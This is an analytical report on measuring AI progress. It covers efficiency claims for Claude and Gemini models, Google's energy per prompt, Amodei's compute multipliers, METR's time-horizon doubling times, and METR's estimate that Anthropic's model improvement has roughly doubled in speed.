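A claim about token savings is easier to interpret when the score is held fixed, though the saving still depends on the model's settings. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens, a factor of 4.2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens, a factor of 1.9. Neither factor measures the saving in compute, because tokens from two different models can take different amounts of compute.

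### Gemini 4 Neon's cost per task

Google says Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at its default setting, "high", according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, reports the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon cost $6.44 at its highest setting, 17% less than Carbon's $7.76, and scored 61 points to Carbon's 60.

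At that setting, Neon used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon, so the saving came entirely from Google charging 25% less per token. Neon may be cheaper for Google to run, but the lower price isn't proof of that. Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon, because it produced tokens almost twice as fast.

The result depends on the setting, the price and the older model used for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives the figures for Argon, which Google released in September.

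| Neon's setting | Compared with | Neon's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Carbon at its standard price | 17% lower |
| High, with the same score as Carbon | Carbon at its standard price | Over 50% lower |
| Highest | Carbon at a temporary half-price discount | About 66% higher |
| Highest | Argon, which scored 53 | 3.2 times as high |

The second row best measures the change in price for a given level of performance, because the scores are equal. But Carbon was only about three weeks old, and halving the price every three weeks would cut it more than 100,000-fold in a year.

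### Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt

Google published an efficiency gain that covers a full year and doesn't depend on its prices. Elsworth and colleagues measured the electricity used by the machines that run Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

The measurement is more complete than most earlier estimates. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of the total, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for extra demand added 0.02, and cooling and other data-centre overhead another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10. None of these figures includes training.

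Elsworth and colleagues attribute the 33-fold fall to software, with a factor of 23 from better models and 1.4 from keeping machines busier. These multiply to about 32, which leaves almost nothing for better chips. The paper lists Google's more efficient chips among the likely causes, so any gain from them must be included in the other two factors. The paper also reports a 44-fold fall in carbon emissions per prompt. This figure includes the effect of cleaner electricity, partly from Google's clean energy purchases, which doesn't make a model more efficient.

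The median also depends on which models people use. The researchers calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and found the one that served the prompt at the 50th percentile. They used that model's average as the figure for the median prompt. They chose the median because a few models with long answers or little traffic can distort the mean.

In an invented example, a large model uses 6 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.3. If the large model handles 60% of prompts, the median is 6 watt-hours. If its share drops to 40%, the median becomes 0.3, which is 20 times lower, although neither model has changed. The mean falls only from 3.7 to 2.6 watt-hours. Google doesn't publish what share of prompts each of its models handles, so outsiders can't tell how much of the factor of 23 came from prompts shifting to smaller models.

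A change in the prompts can have a similar effect. If people ask more short questions, each model's average energy per prompt falls even if any given question takes as much energy as before. Sending easy questions to a small model saves Google energy, but it doesn't reduce the energy needed for a fixed level of performance. That energy could even have fallen more than 33-fold, because the assistant probably also gave better answers in 2025. Measuring the fall would require running the same prompts on the old and new systems and comparing both energy use and answer quality.

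### Amodei's fourfold rate

Company leaders have also estimated gains in training efficiency, which release notes seldom mention. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about four a year. He started from a rate of 1.68 times a year, measured on image classifiers, and thought progress had sped up considerably since.

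Amodei calls each improvement a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a developer can get a score that used to cost $10 million for $5 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds many of them. They are often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. If multipliers combined perfectly, several combinations would produce a fourfold gain:

- Eight multipliers of 1.2 in a year give 4.3.
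- Four multipliers of 1.2 and one of 2 in a year give 4.1.
- One multiplier of 10 every 20 months gives 4 times a year without any others.

Efficiency improvements can overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests of small Transformers, so a company that multiplied the results of separate experiments could overstate its progress. Amodei doesn't say whether he did this or compared complete training methods from different years.

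He says new hardware also shifts the curve, and notes that the figure of 1.68 leaves hardware out. His guess of fourfold may therefore include cheaper computing. If so, dividing it by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49 for hardware leaves about 2.7 for software, close to the usual threefold rate.

Amodei's estimate includes hardware gains, which suits his purpose. He wants to judge whether the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3 was surprising, and that depends on how much the total cost of training has fallen, whatever the cause. He expected a model to cost three to four times less to train than equally good American models from a year earlier. He also judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the American models, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training cost. A cost about eight times lower would therefore fit the existing trend.

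### Counting the same gain twice

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the fourfold rate probably includes gains that outsiders already count as growth in compute, and gives two hypothetical examples involving Anthropic.

In the first, a training run uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. Anthropic then buys more chips, and connecting them all causes delays that reduce the figure to 40%. Engineers rewrite the software and bring the figure back to 60%. This makes the larger cluster 1.5 times as productive, which Anthropic might record as a compute multiplier of 1.5.

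Suppose the cluster doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 chips. Its output was equal to that of 6,000 chips running at full speed before the expansion, 8,000 after it, and 12,000 after the repair. Training compute therefore doubled, and that doubling already includes the engineers' 1.5-fold gain from the repair. An analyst who multiplies the two figures will count the repair twice and conclude that effective compute tripled.

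Byrnes's second example is a new chip that can do arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training method so that the lower precision does little harm, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic could count this as better software, while outsiders would see more operations per dollar and count it as better hardware. Multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice and give 1.69. The saving required both the chip and the engineers' work, so either label is defensible as long as the gain is counted only once.

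Treating a rate that includes hardware gains as purely software can greatly overstate growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and Amodei's fourfold rate is all software, effective compute grows 20-fold. If his rate includes hardware and software improves only 2.7-fold, the correct figure is about 13-fold.

Byrnes also argues that gains from running chips more efficiently can't continue for long at this rate. Chips can't exceed 100% of their peak speed, so a developer that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. At fourfold a year, it would reach that limit in eight months. Large gains are easier when the original code is inefficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and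 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. This is strong evidence that Claude became better at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's own training runs became 52 times faster.

Byrnes's case that the fourfold rate is implausible is weaker. Seven years at that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold, even if progress was slower at first. But Amodei gave fourfold as a recent rate and applied it to 2023 and 2024. If efficiency grew 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and the rate then climbed steadily to fourfold by 2023, the total gain over the seven years to January 2025 would be about 800-fold. That is still a large gain to explain, particularly since Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm after the Transformer contributed less than tenfold.

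### What companies could disclose

Better training data could explain much of the rest. Outsiders can compare published designs, but they can't see the private data that companies buy or generate, or most of their failed experiments. Anthropic can change one part of its method, retrain a model, and measure the difference. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. He counts gains from better data as software progress and considers his estimates consistent with Amodei's.

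Byrnes accepts that some of the multipliers may come from data, though he doesn't think Amodei's description suggests this. He also stresses that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models. Amodei's access to private results is a good reason to take his guess seriously. But nobody outside Anthropic can check which gains the guess includes without those results, and the company has an interest in how people judge its progress and that of competitors such as DeepSeek.

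A company could resolve much of the uncertainty about its efficiency gains without revealing its methods. It could train models of several sizes with last year's complete method and with this year's, using the same chips and numerical precision, and publish the FLOP each needed to reach the same scores. This would separate software gains from hardware gains and show whether the software gains depend on scale. Repeating the comparison with last year's data and this year's method would show how much of the gain came from data. The company would also have to report the compute used to generate artificial data, including the compute for any larger model that produced it.

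If companies published their dollar costs and the share of peak speed that their chips reached, readers could tell whether engineering had saved money without reducing FLOP. For efficiency claims made at a model's release, companies could publish the compute used per completed task at a fixed score, with the settings and dates of the models being compared. Companies that consider these figures too sensitive to publish could let an independent evaluator check them, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access to internal evidence about its pace of progress.

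## Doubling times for the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. Its doubling time is a widely quoted measure of how fast the most capable models improve. An efficiency gain compares the resources needed to reach the same performance at two dates, but the doubling time holds neither performance nor resources fixed. More training compute, better methods and more spending on each task can all lengthen the horizon, and the doubling time doesn't show how much each contributed.

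### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering and AI research, which range from a few seconds to more than eight hours. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line whose slope gives the doubling time.

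A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The model itself may need only minutes to do them.

The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025 equals growth of 3.3 times a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models. In the new estimates, the long-run trend is the same but the recent trend is faster.

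| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly multiple, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

The long-run multiple is 3.6 per year, based on a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. A doubling time of seven months would give 3.3. METR describes progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid" under the revision. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so there are 26% more doublings a year.

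The faster trend came partly from new estimates for old models. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original tasks, and 59 times as long on the revised tasks. The two models came out 21 months apart, so these ratios imply a doubling every 5.2 months on the original tasks and every 3.6 months on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

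### Running out of long tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model often fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's. Longer tasks to replace them are expensive to make because someone has to spend days doing each one. The January version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

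This makes horizon estimates much less precise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. At that rate, the horizon would grow almost 50-fold in a year. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its horizon might be anywhere from equal to the central estimate for Opus 4.5 to 12 times as long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

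METR updated its tests again on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

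The new level roughly matches the earlier trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 5.3 hours in late 2025 would reach 40 hours after ten and a half months. The new level is also higher than Cotra expected in January, when her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

METR also added tasks that software can't score. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But these ratings don't provide a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends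 on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes the kind of work where progress is easiest to measure. Progress on that work is probably also fastest, because developers can train models with automatic checks.

### What a tenfold longer horizon means

GPT-2 could complete tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that took about three hours. GPT-5's tasks were about 5,400 times as long, and the newsletter Understanding AI suggests that they were therefore 5,400 times "harder". This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 5,400 times more capable. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better.

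Under METR's formula, a tenfold longer horizon may only slightly raise a model's chance of completing a particular task. The table gives an invented example with β set to 0.6 for both models.

| Task length | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 10-hour horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 98% | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 1.8 times |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 4.2 times |
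| 100 hours | 2% | 12% | 6.6 times |

An employer with only one-hour tasks would get 1.8 times as many done, while one with week-long tasks would see a much bigger change, though still less than tenfold. The practical value could also rise by more than tenfold if the longer tasks include something nobody could automate at all before.

A model's horizon can grow without the model becoming more efficient. If a model moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks and spends 20 times as much on each, the cost per hour of human work has doubled. At OpenAI, agents' running time has grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI values this use at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. Some of that use goes to more tasks rather than more work on each, but spending more per task would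 raise METR's horizon, which isn't adjusted for cost.

Converting growth in the horizon into an efficiency gain gives implausible results. At the return to compute that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, a tenfold longer horizon requires about 160 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in the same year, software improvements have to account for the remaining factor of 32. A gain that large is possible, but the estimated return comes from models without reasoning training, and the factor of 32 would include any gain from spending more compute on each answer.

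### Half the time or four times in five

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. With β at 0.6, it is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The higher standard matters when mistakes are harmful or hard to notice.

If β, which sets how steeply success falls with task length, stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace. If success falls more gradually for newer models, the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that reliable human times are harder to get for such short tasks.

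### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 suggest that progress sped up, but a later starting date can produce a shorter doubling time by chance. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally on four measures: its Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

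The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time, to the results up to a certain date. They judged each curve by how well it predicted the following six months, not by how well it fitted the earlier results. Then they added another result and repeated the process.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted the first three measures better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line then rose two to three times as steeply. On the ECI, this is the change from about 6 points a year to 14. On the time horizon, growth of 3 times a year would become 9 to 27 times.

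METR's fastest figure, 17-fold growth, comes from a single line fitted to all models since 2024. That period covers releases from before and after reasoning models appeared, so the yearly rate includes a one-off jump. Some of the growth may therefore not repeat.

Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines. The data show that progress became faster, but it could have moved to a new steady rate or still be accelerating. The cause is also unclear, because developers began using more inference compute and reinforcement learning within the same few months. The faster progress could come from higher spending as well as better methods. The test covers the whole industry, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one company.

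WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on that kind of problem. The result would fit the view that the speedup is largest where developers aim for it. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

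METR points out that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and rarely involve other people. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap makes the benchmark trend badly misleading. He compared 80% horizons on benchmarks with 80% horizons on work that OpenAI and Google employees gave to their companies' models. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The frontier benchmark horizon on 1 September, which Naam puts at 26.7 hours, was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

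The smaller ratios are the fairer comparison, because the larger ones also include the distance between each company's models and the frontier. But even the smaller ratios depend on benchmark horizons that Naam inferred from ECI scores, and an error in that conversion would change the size of the gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam draws on, estimates how often agents complete delegated research tasks without human help. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

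| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On this evidence, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's systems on the company's own research is a few hours at most, far short of a working week. Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims are compatible because a system that can do some tasks of that length may still fail at most of them.

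Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work.

### Level and growth

The doubling time can be right even if there is a large gap between benchmarks and real work. If the horizon on real work were always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, the two would double equally fast. The horizon on real work would lag by about five doublings, which is 18 months at the recent pace and three years at the older one.

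*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people, including tasks that nobody completed. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that grows with task length could distort the doubling time more. For example, if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

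Naam also disputes the growth rate. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period for this comparison, because even a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts growth of only about 2.2 times.

The March and October figures cover a longer period. Applying METR's formula to them, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives a rough estimate of both horizons.

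| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimate for the 80% horizon is the weaker of the two, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But it is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply, and it supports his claim that this horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew about fivefold a year, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than the original one. So whether real work is keeping up with the benchmarks depends partly on how reliable the work has to be.

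Neither doubling time isolates improvement in the models, because the tasks changed too. OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even with the same model. They may also have started delegating vaguer or more ambitious tasks of the same length, which would lower the success rate.

Some real tasks also fail however capable the model is, because the instructions are wrong or the idea can't work. If one task in six is like this and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon falls by a factor of 1.6, but the 80% horizon falls by a factor of about eight. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of Naam's 33-fold gap. They would explain slow growth only if their share were rising. Measuring growth on real work would require giving successive models the same sample of past assignments, with the same budget and the same judges.

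## The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

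Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

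### A ratio of two slopes

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets have little overlap, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on the public index.

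Neither index has a true zero, so the analysis compares slopes. It splits the history of scores at a chosen point, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post that redraws METR's graph, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

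METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and a factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would inflate the competitors' scores and might make 1.4 too low.

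### What a doubling requires of software

If overall progress has doubled in speed but training compute hasn't accelerated, software's own rate must have more than doubled.

Suppose training compute used to grow 4x a year and software improved 3x a year, so that effective compute grew 12x a year. Doubling that rate on a logarithmic scale gives 12², or 144x a year. If training compute still grows 4x a year, software has to improve 36x a year, which is 3.3 times its former logarithmic rate (ln 36 / ln 3 ≈ 3.3).

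The same calculation for METR's other ratios shows how much depends on the choice of analysis:

| Ratio of slopes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly software gain needed | Change in software's logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 times | 3.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 | 32 times | 8 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.9 | 112 times | 28 times | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 144 times | 36 times | 3.3 times |
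| 2.9 | 1,350 times | 340 times | 5.3 times |

The calculation assumes that each point on the index represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed for the public index. It also counts any improvement from longer answers as a software gain. If software had previously improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, doubling the speed of overall progress would require software to improve 400-fold a year. That is higher than any estimate Ho collected, so at least one of the doubling, the tenfold rate and the conversion between them is probably wrong.

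Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that compute multipliers, Anthropic's term for individual efficiency gains, must be growing about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the withheld evidence. This estimate is lower than 3.3, which implies that software already accounted for a larger share of progress. The figure would be 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed two-thirds. With compute growing 4 times a year, software gains would have been 4 times a year in the first case and 16 times a year in the second.

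Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work. In a simple economic model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute hasn't accelerated, making discoveries 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the acceleration and in AI's share of it, Cotra puts the increase in labour at 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Every researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day, which a company couldn't achieve just by hiring ten times as many people.

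The result depends heavily on the exponents. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 5.2 times as much labour if labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, and 27 times as much if it mattered half as much. With METR's ratio of 1.4 and equal exponents, the increase would be less than fourfold before allowing for harder discoveries.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. That figure comes from informal Slack polls, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, and 12 was the highest of the estimates. The match between this figure and Cotra's model is therefore only weak support for the model.

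### AI's share and the withheld evidence

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, the 80% figure implies that it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI.

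METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and says it has no decisive evidence for it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic removed the words that identify it. METR also found that AI can't yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

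Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. It withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including:

- estimates of algorithmic progress
- key intermediate measures
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, but outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to check whether software had accelerated as much as the index implies. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that readers also can't check.

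Publishing the evidence might not resolve the question. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain very unsure how to interpret it. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the internal data and was free to say that important parts were missing. METR also disclosed reasons to be cautious about its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

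### The speedup that OpenAI had first

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer on AI nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI assistance. The best score on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the industry for a while. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't accelerate in 2024, but they began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

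On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. The industry's leading models didn't speed up twice and aren't now improving at four times the original rate. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why they should be needed to explain a similar change at Anthropic.

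METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers gives a rough check on whether Anthropic was only catching up with the rest of the industry. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024, so the leading models were already improving at the faster rate for nearly all of METR's baseline period. If Anthropic had only caught up with that rate, including the other developers should bring the ratio close to 1, or to about 1.2 if the faster rate began only with o1 in September 2024. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 suggests that late adoption explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration, but perhaps not all of it.

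The timing also fits the theory poorly. Anthropic released its first model with extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break in METR's analysis. nostalgebraist can be right only if the large gains came from a later expansion of reasoning training. That is possible, and it is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

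Both explanations involve faster software progress, but they lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic caught up with a method that OpenAI already had, there is no particular reason to expect the rate to increase again. If Anthropic's models are speeding up the research that produces better models, the rate could keep increasing.

### A jump with the Mythos models

Another possibility is that most of the change was a single jump. Mythos is a line of Anthropic models above Opus, which was previously the company's most capable line. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about 1 point above it.

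A one-time jump can look like a steeper slope for a while. In an invented example, a score rises by 15 points a year and also jumps by 6 points during the first year after the break. It gains 21 points that year, so progress looks 1.4 times as fast as before. After two years it has gained 36 points, or 18 a year, and the ratio is 1.2. If there was only a jump, the ratio should keep falling towards 1 as new models appear.

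Anthropic's ratio instead rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the recent unreleased models were added. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump and no change in slope. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep making better AI systems.

The unreleased models are strong evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but they don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. When dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 refit the graph this way, the fit was good and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. In dprkay's view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

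The graph also has fewer independent results than points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models. They score within 1.7 points of the public versions, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

A larger training run could explain some of the jump. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but dprkay suggests this may be true of the overall trend but not of each model. If Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 was well below it, the gap between them would partly reflect how much compute Anthropic used for each.

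If dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the fitted line rises by about 35 points a year, faster than the line through the Mythos models. The two lines would soon cross, so the two slopes can't both last. One explanation is that Anthropic trains its smaller models partly on Mythos's outputs, in which case some of their progress would be catching up with Mythos.

### The date of the break

METR compares progress before and after October 2025, but a different date would give a different ratio. Epoch AI reduced this problem in one part of its April test by using a statistical criterion to decide whether the data supported a break and where to put it. With only a year of results after the break, even that method can't locate the change very precisely.

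The date also affects how much of the acceleration could be due to AI. Researchers need time to learn how to use a better model, and the improvements they make with it take longer still to reach a finished product. dprkay guesses that gains in pre-training take three to six months longer to appear than gains in post-training. The Mythos models therefore came too late to have caused an acceleration that began in October 2025. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released at about that time, might have contributed if staff were already using it, but its effects should have taken some months to appear.

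### Benchmarks near their ceiling

METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models answer almost every question correctly. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities more generally as "getting harder to measure". In the public index's formula, a one-percentage-point error in a benchmark score changes the estimated capability about 13 times as much when the score is 98% as when it is 50%.

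Saturation makes the recent slope less certain, but not necessarily too steep. If some answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model can't score 100%, and the index will understate progress near the top. Training aimed at the benchmarks has the opposite effect, and METR accepts that it may have raised the estimate.

Replacing saturated tests with harder ones creates another problem. Developers choose new benchmarks partly based on what current models can't do, then train on similar tasks. dprkay suggests that this cycle could make scores follow straight lines even when the underlying progress doesn't. The apparent change in slope could also be noise that happens to match what people expected.

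### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had said three months earlier, in its August risk report, that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its products and internal systems.

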